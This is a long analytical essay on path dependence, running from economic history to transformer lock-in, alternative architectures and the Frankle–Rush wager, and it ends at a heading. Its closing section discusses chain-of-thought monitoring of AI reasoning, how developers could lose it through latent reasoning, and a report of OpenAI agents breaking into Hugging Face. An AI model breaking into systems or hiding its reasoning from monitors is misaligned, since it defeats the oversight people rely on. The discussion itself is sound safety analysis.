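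But in another version of the model, the worse technology is certain to win. Each customer gets 10 from choosing A, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A, or 4 from choosing B, plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter of B. The first customer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. The first 100 customers receive 1,495 in total, but they would have received 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

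### What the model assumes

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) presents an earlier version of the model and lists its simplifying assumptions. Customers must choose a technology when their old equipment wears out, so they can't wait for one to improve. They gain nothing from people who adopt after them, so they don't need to predict what others will do. Nobody owns either technology or can change its price. The benefits of adoption keep growing. Arthur noted that if they level off, the two technologies can share the market.

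The assumption about ownership matters most to the critics. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argue that a company that owned the better technology would pay people to start using it. In the example where everyone chooses A, B's owner would have to pay the first customer 6, the second 5.7, and so on for 20 customers, a total of 63. B could then compete without payments, and its owner could charge the next 80 customers up to 948 in total for the extra value B gives them over A.

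AI companies own their models and can use this strategy. But nobody can later charge for a published research method, so Arthur's assumptions fit competition between methods better than competition between products.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three claims people make when they call an outcome path-dependent. They illustrate the claims with the contest between two home video formats, in which VHS beat Sony's Betamax.

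| Degree | What the claim means | What it would mean for VHS |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice has lasting effects but does no harm | The two formats were equally good |
| Second | The choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known in time, or correcting it costs too much | Betamax later proved better in ways that early buyers couldn't foresee |
| Third | The choice is worse, and people had both the knowledge and a feasible way to do better | Most early buyers preferred Betamax, but none knew that the others did too |

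Only third-degree path dependence is a remediable error. First-degree path dependence leaves nothing to correct, and in second-degree cases people did as well as they could, given what they knew and what change would have cost.

Suppose 1,000 firms use A, and each would gain $300 if they all moved to B. Moving costs each firm $200, and no firm will move alone. If a trade association could organise the move for $50 a firm, each would end up $50 better off, so staying with A would be a remediable error. If organising it cost $150 a firm, each would lose $50 by moving. Liebowitz and Margolis count the cost of organising as a real cost, and they doubt that remediable errors last long in markets, because someone can usually profit by correcting them.

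The economic historian Puffert replies in *Path Dependence*, a survey of the debate, that most of the disputed cases involve people who couldn't foresee how a technology would develop. He accepts that the test for remediable errors can help a government decide whether to intervene, but finds it much less useful for explaining what happened. AI forecasters need that kind of explanation more than they need to judge the market, because they have to predict which design developers will commit to, even when it is a worse one chosen because nobody could have known better.

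### Keyboards, video recorders and coal wagons

The most famous disputed case is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) attributed its success to timing. The keyboard's designer arranged the letters partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming. Typing schools then happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout.

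David also repeated a claim that typists who switched to the Dvorak layout, introduced in the 1930s, would recover the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The US Navy reported good results for Dvorak in 1944, but the layout's inventor apparently helped oversee the test, and a later government test didn't confirm those results, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite give Dvorak an advantage of between 2 and 6 per cent. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10 per cent.

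Someone who types for two hours a day would save just under six minutes a day by becoming 5 per cent faster. If retraining took 100 hours, she would need more than four years of working days to save that much time, so keeping QWERTY is probably not a remediable error.

David's explanation of how QWERTY won has held up better. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but Puffert points out that they give no evidence that any did when QWERTY was taking over. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, disagrees with David for a different reason. He argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient for the users and machines of their time, which would mean that accident explains less of their success.

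Betamax lost the American home video market to VHS despite an early lead. Sony had the market almost to itself for nearly two years before RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977. RCA's machine could record for four hours and Betamax for two, and Liebowitz and Margolis report that VHS was outselling Betamax within months. Increasing returns later helped VHS win, as rental shops stocked more films in the more popular format.

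The strongest evidence of a costly lock-in comes from British railways, which used small, outdated coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott's estimate that modern wagons and matching equipment would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent. But collieries and other firms owned many of the old wagons, and the law made the railways carry them or pay heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the wagons. Britain modernised the wagons only after nationalising the railways and the mines. Keeping the old wagons may have been a remediable error, but Scott didn't estimate what it would have cost to change the ownership rules earlier.

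### Nuclear reactors

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. According to Puffert, the economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this design won because it was ready first. Engineers had developed it for submarines, and during the Cold War governments cared more about quickly demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear technology than about finding the best reactor. After that, engineers knew more about light-water reactors than about any other kind, so it made sense to keep building them.

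A learning curve can keep a better design out of the market. Suppose costs fall by 10 per cent each time the number of reactors of a given design doubles. If the first reactor of the established design cost 100, the 64th costs about 53. A rival design that starts at 80 is cheaper for the same number built, but it won't match the established design's current price until its 16th reactor, so each utility would rather let someone else buy the first 15.

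Cowan thought there were good scientific reasons to believe that other reactor designs could have been better if engineers had developed them as much. That is hard to test without building many reactors. Real costs also didn't fall steadily, since American reactors became much more expensive in the 1970s even as engineers gained experience.

### Petrol and electric cars

In 1900, American manufacturers made more steam cars and more electric cars than petrol cars. Arthur suggests that petrol gained its decisive lead over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models were temporarily better than steam cars. Large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study, which found that a modern steam car could weigh about the same as a petrol car and cost no more to fuel. This suggests that steam could have become competitive with enough development,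 though not that it would have been better.

Luck is a less convincing explanation for why petrol cars replaced electric ones. A kilogram of petrol contains about 12,000 watt-hours of energy. Even if an early engine turned only a tenth of that into motion, it got 1,200 watt-hours from each kilogram, while a lead battery of the time held perhaps 25 per kilogram. Drivers who wanted to travel long distances had a good reason to choose petrol, regardless of who had bought the first cars.

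Electric cars came back about a century later. Lithium-ion batteries had improved largely because people wanted better portable devices, such as phones and laptops, and governments supported electric cars with subsidies and emissions rules. By 2024, more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric, counting plug-in hybrids. Petrol's lead had lasted for generations, but it began to shrink once the battery, the most important part of an electric car, had improved in a market where petrol engines didn't compete.

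### Inventors who reach the same answer

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, think such accidents hardly affect the overall course of technology. They argue that people discover technologies in roughly the same order regardless of their choices, because each invention requires earlier ones and a problem often has only one efficient solution.

Skeptics of path dependence find their best evidence in simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the method that factories still use to make aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert K. Merton considered multiple discoveries the normal pattern in science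 and thought that discoveries made only once needed special explanation.

If ten independent groups each have a 10 per cent chance of inventing something in any given year, the chance that at least one succeeds within five years is

$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 0.995.$$

If one group gives up, the chance falls only to about 0.991, so one laboratory's decision to stop may make almost no difference to whether an invention is made. But if the ten groups are working on two different designs, the calculation doesn't predict which design will come first. If the winner then gains a lead of the kind Arthur describes, the invention could take either form.

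Barnett and colleagues also compare civilisations that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency, monumental buildings, cities laid out in grids, and bureaucracies that collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues picked these examples, like the aluminium process, because they support the argument. A fair test would also count the technologies that only one civilisation had.

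Their examples of failed bans have the same weakness. Britain couldn't stop smugglers from taking designs for industrial machinery abroad in the early nineteenth century, and American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Catholic rulers censored the printing press but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. These cases show that governments can fail to control a technology many people want. Showing that they usually fail would require counting the successes too.

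The founders also apply their argument to language models. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. But by 2020 researchers already had the transformer and were training large language models. The short delay shows that a company quickly took the next step on a path it was already following, but it is weak evidence that every path would have led there.

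### Wheels without carts

Drago disputes the claim that all civilisations end up with the same technologies. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently. Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. The Maya had no carts or wagons, even though they built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long.

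One common explanation for why Mesoamericans hardly used the wheel is that they had no animals suitable for pulling carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows or pulled handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods on their backs. His reply weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a wheelbarrow is much less useful than an ox-drawn wagon, especially in the mountains. The example shows that a society can know how a technology works and still hardly use it. Similarly, an AI design that researchers have demonstrated may never find many buyers.

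Drago also points to technologies that people invented and then lost. The ancient Greeks built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody built anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. The recipe for Roman concrete disappeared for nearly two thousand years.

Barnett and colleagues could answer that Mexico has plenty of wheels today and that engineers have better materials than Roman concrete. Drago calls this sort of answer unfalsifiable, because no delay would be long enough to count against it. Barnett and colleagues could meet this objection by naming a period, such as twenty years, within which a technology should spread once it becomes possible, but then the wheel and Roman concrete would both count against their view.

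Drago uses the recent history of AI to argue that people's choices also affect when a technology arrives. Google published the transformer paper, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who didn't expect a return, and most of its staff didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. That estimate is speculative, but the choices clearly didn't follow from profit alone.

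### Why competition can make technology look inevitable

Allan Dafoe offered a way to reconcile these views in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argued that economic and military competition can push societies towards the same technologies even though people make real choices. A society can refuse a technology that makes its rivals richer or stronger, but it may then lose trade, territory or independence. Other societies adopt the technology to avoid those losses. After a few centuries, nearly every surviving society uses it, and its spread looks inevitable.

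This process is slow when the advantage is small. If a technology makes one country's economy grow 2 percentage points faster than its rival's, the ratio of its economy to the rival's will rise by about 22 per cent in ten years and about sevenfold in a hundred. A rival that can easily do without the technology for a decade may therefore not survive a century without it.

Dafoe therefore thought that the scale of the analysis largely determines which view fits, and that both can be accurate. Someone who studies many societies over centuries will mostly see competition at work, while someone who studies one laboratory over five years will see engineers arguing, customers changing their minds, and managers choosing between several workable designs.

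The strength of competition matters too. Japan did little to improve its guns for about two centuries while it was largely closed to foreigners and faced no serious threat from abroad. After American warships arrived in 1853, it began to acquire modern weapons and industry. Competition selects only for things that help a society or company compete. It may strongly favour an AI system that does a job faster, but it does not favour either of two systems that are equally fast, cheap and reliable.

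AI companies compete intensely and copy one another quickly, so Dafoe's mechanism may act on them faster than it acted on ancient states. But they can agree on standards or be subject to the same laws, and either would reduce the pressure to adopt whatever gives a short-term advantage.

### What may be fixed and what may be open

The case for inevitability is strongest for broad capabilities. When many groups have the knowledge to develop a capability and would profit from it, one of them will probably succeed. Several companies are trying to build AI that can do most office work. If such AI can be built at an affordable price, it will probably be built even if any one of these companies fails or refuses to build it.

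Early history affects a technology's form more than it affects whether the technology gets built. Puffert writes that most engineers have favoured a wider railway gauge than the usual 4 feet 8½ inches. George Stephenson brought that gauge from the coal tramways near Newcastle to the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, and more than half of the world's railway routes now use it. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Either team would have built a railway, but the choice between them affected engineers around the world for almost two centuries. In computing, researchers describe a similar effect as the "hardware lottery", in which an idea succeeds partly because it suits existing chips.

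Competition constrains some design choices more than others. If Gwern is right about how much firms gain by removing human review, competition will make it hard for them to keep a person involved in every decision. But if one large model and several small ones do the job equally well, competition needn't determine which they use.

People may also be able to change the order in which two technologies arrive, as long as neither depends on the other. Drago argues that tools for cyberattacks don't in principle have to come before tools for defence. Subsidies for renewable energy show that governments can also speed up a technology before it is profitable, but governments can't make up for a missing prerequisite, such as computers powerful enough to build GPT-4 in 1990.

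People can often change when a technological outcome arrives, even if they can't change the outcome itself. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues by a self-described technodeterminist, compares this to the end of the British Empire. India and Canada were both going to become independent, but Canada did so gradually and peacefully, while India's partition displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. A five-year delay in the arrival of autonomous AI could give legislators time to act, even though it might look trivial to a future historian. The EU's AI Act, for example, took a little over three years from proposal to entry into force.

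## Whether AI research is locked into its present architecture

As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, most leading language models of 2026 are versions of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. The design may have lasted because it is the best available, or because it suited the chips of its day and companies then built their chips, software and expertise around it. If the second explanation is right, researchers could discover a better architecture and still struggle to get anyone to use it.

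### Why transformers suited the chips

Before 2017, language researchers mostly used recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text, called its state. If $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, the new state depends on that token and the previous state:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

A recurrent neural network can't compute its hundredth state until it has computed the ninety-ninth. The most successful version, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), improved how the network selected which information to keep, but it still computed its states one at a time.

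A transformer avoids this wait during training. The training program already has the whole passage, so it can compute the predictions for every position at once. For a passage of 4,000 tokens, a recurrent network with one layer needs 4,000 steps in a row. A transformer with 50 layers needs about 50, each with a vast number of independent multiplications. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, are very good at this work. The advantage largely disappears when the model generates text, because it must choose each token before starting on the next.

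### What attention costs

In a transformer, each token produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The attention mechanism compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, and takes an average of their values that gives more weight to close matches. With the queries, keys and values stacked into tables *Q*, *K* and *V*, the calculation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

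where $d_k$ is the length of each key and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Attention needs about 500,000 comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 5 billion for one of 100,000. The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. *The End of Transformers?* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) puts the total computation at roughly $n^2d + nd^2$ for *n* tokens and an internal representation of *d* numbers. If *d* is 8,000, the first term, which is attention's, is an eighth of the second at 1,000 tokens but 12.5 times as large at 100,000. Attention therefore accounts for little of the computation when a model reads a short e-mail, but most of it when the model reads a box of legal documents.

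The model also has to store the keys and values for every token it has read. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* puts their size at about 320 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights and a text of a million tokens. That is more memory than most single chips have.

Linear attention avoids both costs by changing how the model compares tokens. It replaces the usual score with a product $\phi(q)^\top\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is some fixed transformation. The sum over earlier tokens can then be regrouped (leaving out the division that makes the weights add up to 1):

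$$\sum_{i \le t} \phi(q_t)^\top \phi(k_i)\, v_i^\top = \phi(q_t)^\top S_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)\,v_t^\top.$$

The table $S_t$ stays the same size however long the text gets, so the thousandth token costs no more than the tenth.

State-space models, which come from control theory, also keep a state of fixed size. In the simplest kind, the update is $h_t = Ah_{t-1} + Bx_t$. Because this is linear, a chip can combine the steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes about 12 rounds for 4,096 tokens. So these models are recurrent but, unlike the old recurrent networks, don't have to process tokens one after another in training. Mamba, the best-known example, lets $A$ and $B$ vary with the input, so what the state retains depends on the input.

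But a fixed state can hold only a limited amount of information. A directory of 100,000 ten-digit telephone numbers contains about 3.3 million bits. A model whose state holds a million bits has to lose most of the directory, however much it is trained, while a transformer can look up any entry still in its memory. Fichtl and colleagues cite proofs that models with constant memory can't reliably copy long texts or recall arbitrary items from them.

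### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, by the 1960s, and they had combined it with deep networks for images by 1989. Yet most of the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising.

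Hooker largely blames the central processing units in ordinary computers, which handle complicated instructions well but are slow at multiplying large tables of numbers. GPUs, built for graphics and video games, do this much faster, but researchers began using them for neural networks only in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

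Chips built specially for neural networks could make it harder for researchers to switch methods again. Hooker reports that a new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers. Arthur's model describes this kind of increasing return. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect other kinds of language model, but *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can write algorithms for hardware still in development and so help create a market for it.

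The chips have already affected the transformer's rivals. According to Fichtl and colleagues, the designers of Mamba's second version accepted slightly less expressive power so that it would train much faster on modern chips. The designers could compete only by fitting their model to the hardware that transformers had helped make standard.

Still, in Hooker's example, hardware only delayed neural networks. They succeeded decades later thanks to chips developed for an unrelated market, much as batteries developed for phones later helped electric cars. Hooker also concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

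### How much the architecture matters

Being locked into one architecture would matter little if every reasonable architecture performed about equally well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this. It starts from an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the computation a language model needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

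Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They swapped older components into a small modern transformer and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the individual reductions. This left nearly all of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

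They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. To reach an easy accuracy target, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer. For a harder target, it needed 29 times as much. Suppose the avoidable part of the error falls as $C^{-\alpha}$ for the transformer and more slowly, as $C^{-\beta}$, for the LSTM, where *C* is the computation used in training. The transformer's advantage then grows as

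$$C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}.$$

The growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues report imply an exponent of about 0.35, so the advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. By contrast, the transformer's later refinements helped by about the same factor at every size the researchers tested.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to about $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations, which was typical of notable models in 2023 but well below the largest training runs. At that scale, the total gain is a factor of 3,360. The move from the LSTM to an early transformer accounts for a factor of 352, or 72 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributes a further factor of 3.7.

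All the models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023, so the extrapolation is very long. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train transformers well, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped the LSTM.

Even so, the result is evidence against the view that transformers won only because they suited the chips. Gundlach and colleagues counted arithmetic operations rather than hours, so their comparison didn't penalize recurrent networks for leaving most of a GPU idle, and the transformer still won. But they compared it with a kind of LSTM that researchers could have built in 2012, and left out Mamba and the newer recurrent designs, so their result doesn't show whether the transformer is still the best choice.

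These findings also suggest that a laboratory could reject a better architecture by judging it only on a small experiment. Suppose a new design needs twice as much computation as a transformer in that experiment, but its efficiency relative to the transformer improves by a factor of 2.2 with every tenfold increase in scale. It would overtake the transformer before the experiment was ten times larger, and at a million times the scale it would need less than a fiftieth of the computation.

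Architecture has mattered less since the transformer became standard. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined publicly known training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Better text improved efficiency 12-fold, while better recipes improved it only 3.7-fold. Their oldest recipe was GPT-2, already a transformer, so these results are compatible with a large gain from the original switch to transformers. Their experiments were also small, and they suspect that good data matters less for bigger models.

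### The alternatives in released models

Alternatives to the transformer have done best when combined with ordinary attention layers. MiniMax-01, which the Chinese company MiniMax released in January 2025, used linear attention in seven of every eight layers and ordinary attention in the eighth. The ordinary attention layers let the model look up details that the other layers had lost. Jamba, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, mixes Mamba layers with attention layers. Fichtl and colleagues report that Jamba processed text about three times as fast as comparable transformers and could handle texts two to seven times as long.

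Alibaba has gone furthest with this approach among the large developers. Its Qwen3-Next used linear attention in three-quarters of its layers, and Alibaba kept the same mixture for Qwen3.5 in February 2026. *At the base, the architecture wars are over*, a 2026 newsletter article, reports that open models have broadly converged on transformers that combine a few layers of full attention with many layers that need less computation. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their architectures, but according to the article, most people believe they use something similar.

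MiniMax, by contrast, returned to full attention in every layer for its M2 model in October 2025. The company said its hybrids had matched full attention on the usual benchmarks but were worse at complex reasoning with many steps once the models got larger. It also said the software for running linear attention was less mature, which prevented much of the theoretical reduction in computation. The first reason suggests that full attention is better for some work, and the second is what Hooker would predict. MiniMax had more to gain than almost anyone from making linear attention succeed, so its return to full attention is stronger evidence than the reluctance of companies that never tried linear attention.

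Phones and other devices that run small models are a better market for alternatives to the transformer, because their memory is limited. RWKV-7, a recurrent model with 1.5 billion weights, scored 70.8 on a test of everyday common sense, compared with 67.9 for the Qwen2.5 transformer of the same size. On a broad test of academic knowledge, RWKV-7 scored 43.3 and Qwen2.5 scored 60.9. Fichtl and colleagues, who collected these scores, warn that the developers trained and tested their models in different ways.

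A text diffusion model starts with a block of blanks or random tokens and fills in or corrects many of them in each round, rather than producing one token after another as ordinary models do. If it fills 20 tokens a round, it needs 50 rounds for a 1,000-token answer, whereas an ordinary model needs 1,000 passes. Each round involves more arithmetic, but GPUs handle that well. Google demonstrated Gemini Diffusion in May 2025, and the start-up Inception sells a family of diffusion models called Mercury, which it promotes mainly for their speed.

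The best-known text diffusion models use transformers to predict missing text, so they run well on chips designed for transformers. *Beyond Moore's Law* nonetheless treats text diffusion as a rival that these chips might hold back. If such models replaced today's chatbots, they would generate text differently but keep most of the same architecture.

### The Frankle–Rush wager

Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that a "Transformer-like" model would still have the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027.

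S4, an early state-space model, had impressed Rush, and he wanted to believe that a small academic lab could still produce something radically new. But by October 2022 he expected to lose, as he said on the CS224U podcast (2022). Companies plan their largest training runs years ahead, so they avoid risky changes. He also thought that chipmakers would build transformers into their hardware, which would make transformers more dominant and other designs harder to explore.

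With less than three months left, Frankle is in the stronger position. In July 2025, Fichtl and colleagues found that none of the top ten models on a leading public chatbot ranking was known to use an alternative architecture. Since then, hybrids have become more common, but no purely recurrent or state-space model has taken the lead.

Forecasters disagreed. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), a question much like the wager, stood at 98 per cent in October 2025, though only 19 people had answered it. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market, had Frankle's side at only 64 per cent in April 2026. Traders there had asked whether hybrids such as Jamba would count as transformers, which may explain part of the gap. If the best model on New Year's Day has attention in a quarter of its layers, the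 two men will have to decide whether it counts as "Transformer-like".

Winning the bet wouldn't prove that Frankle's side benefited from lock-in. Transformers would also still be ahead if nobody had found anything better.

### The case for another paradigm

Some researchers think the argument about attention misses the main problem, which is how AI systems learn. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks that predicting text will never produce human-level intelligence. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. That comes to

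$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\times10^{6} \approx 1.2\times10^{14}$$

bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The child learns from this how objects move and fall, which hardly anyone writes down.

LeCun wants AI to learn a "world model" that predicts what will happen after an action, and then to plan by comparing the predicted results. His systems predict an abstract description of a video instead of every pixel, so they can leave out details nobody can predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. In 2025 his group at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video. After about 62 more hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it hadn't seen. He has since left Meta to start a company that develops world models.

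He has also argued that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is

$$(1-e)^n.$$

If a language model makes a mistake on one token in a thousand and never corrects any, its chance of producing 1,000 tokens without a mistake is 37 per cent, and its chance of producing 10,000 is less than 0.01 per cent. If it corrects 99 per cent of its mistakes, the chance that none remain after 10,000 tokens rises to about 90 per cent. Models that reason at length often correct themselves, so LeCun's argument that errors compound has become one of his weaker ones.

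In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue that AI is running out of useful human data in fields such as mathematics and programming. They also argue that a system that imitates people can't easily discover what people don't know. A model trained on the writings of a thousand years ago would have explained physics in the terms of that time, and would have had to test its ideas against the world to correct them.

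Silver and Sutton therefore expect agents to learn over months or years from the results of their own actions. A health assistant, for instance, could learn whether its advice had worked from the user's heart rate and sleep, instead of relying on a person to judge whether the advice sounded good. Their example of early progress is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by practising with a program that checked them.

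Steven Byrnes expects a larger break. He thinks the human cortex runs a fairly simple general learning algorithm that researchers haven't yet discovered, and that AI built on a similar algorithm will overtake language models. His main evidence is that people invented language, science and industry without examples to copy. He doubts that a group of language models, left alone for centuries with no new human data, could do anything comparable. Once someone finds the algorithm, he expects very fast progress, with far less computing power and far fewer researchers than language models have needed.

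Language models have made some of these doubts harder to defend, including the claim that text prediction could never support long, original chains of reasoning. By the summer of 2026, general models were getting perfect scores on the mathematics olympiad, and Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research under human supervision. But these results come from fields where computers can check much of the work. They give little evidence about whether AI needs to understand the physical world, as LeCun claims, or whether a model can keep learning on the job for years, as Byrnes thinks it must.

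The results also fit Silver and Sutton's view fairly well, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. An agent that learns to program from test results is learning from experience, even though it started by imitating people. The remaining disagreement is about how much imitation such agents will need first.

The present architecture could obstruct some of these proposals more than others. V-JEPA 2 uses transformers, and AlphaProof contains a language model, so both benefit from chips designed for transformers. Byrnes's algorithm might run poorly on those chips, but if it needs little computing power, a small team could still run it. Lock-in would most hinder a design that needs both unusual chips and an enormous training run to show that it works.

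### What researchers believe and what they study

Many researchers doubt that present methods are enough to produce artificial general intelligence. In a survey for the 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to succeed.

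The survey had 475 respondents, just over half of them from North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. About 67 per cent worked in universities and 19 per cent in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Academics may be more willing than company staff to criticise the methods companies sell, but they have less access to the largest models.

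The question also asked about making all current approaches bigger, not only language models. Someone who expected transformers to succeed after one more important idea, such as a better long-term memory, could have agreed with the majority, and so could someone who expected a completely new architecture. The report's panel also worked between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, before most of the progress in reasoning models and agents.

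Researchers who expect present methods to fall short don't necessarily work on replacements. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger et al., 2020) found that the range of topics in AI papers grew when deep learning first spread, then stopped growing and perhaps began to shrink. Companies concentrated on a narrower set of topics than universities, including language, computer vision and the hardware for larger deep learning systems. Klinger and colleagues suggest that smaller universities helped preserve variety, but that collaborations with companies may draw academics towards the dominant methods.

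The study predates ChatGPT, so it can't show how the boom in language models has affected research. Concentrating on one method can also be sensible when it works much better than the others. Whether research has become too concentrated depends on how many good ideas nobody is testing, and those are hard to count.

Funding for other approaches exists. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said another age of research would begin in 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview. A doctoral student with an unfamiliar architecture has a much harder time getting funding, because a design that improves with scale may look ordinary in any experiment a university can afford.

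## Whether future systems will reason in readable text

People can inspect some of a leading model's reasoning because the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers adopted this method, called chain of thought, because it improved the answers, and the safety benefit was a by-product. They could drop it if another method gave equally good answers for less money. Competition might lead companies to abandon readable reasoning even though many of their researchers want to keep it.

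### Why models write their reasoning out

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. The largest models probably have around 100, according to *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a September 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Each layer works on the results of the one before, so the model can take only about 100 steps in a row before it produces a token. The last layer's results can get back to the first layer only as a token, so a calculation that needs 1,000 steps in a row must pass through text at least nine times.

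Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* points out that models' reasoning text is usually readable because developers first train the models to predict what people write. Reinforcement learning then mostly rewards the final result, so the reasoning steps don't have to stay readable. Some models drift into jargon or mix English with Chinese.

A model's written steps reveal the most about its reasoning when it can't do the task without them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work finding that on sufficiently hard tasks, the chain of thought becomes a necessary part of the computation. Similarly, most people can add 7 and 5 in their heads but need paper to multiply two five-digit numbers, and anyone who reads their written work can see how they did it.

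Companies use other AI models to scan a model's chain of thought for signs of unauthorised behaviour. Peter Wildeford, policy director at a Washington think tank, says that reading chains of thought was one of the few ways to work out how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Kahn 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*).

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls monitoring a model's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The paper has 41 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. Developers could lose the opportunity by changing the rewards in reinforcement learning (for instance, to favor reasoning that looks good to a reader) or by adopting an architecture that reasons without text.

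### How much a token leaves out

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most

$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits}.$$

An internal vector of 5,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 80,000 bits, about 4,800 times as much as a token. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress, uses a similar comparison to argue that latent reasoning could pass on over 1,000 times more information than a token.

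A model can use less of that information than the vector's storage size suggests. Many of the 5,000 numbers vary together, and small differences in a number often have no effect on later layers. If those layers can distinguish only 16 values in each of 200 independent directions, the vector conveys 800 bits, or about 48 times as much as the token. A written chain of reasoning can also run to thousands of tokens, and a transformer can use many of its internal results for earlier tokens. Text still limits the flow of information, but much less than the comparison between 16.6 and 80,000 bits suggests.

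### The pressure towards latent reasoning

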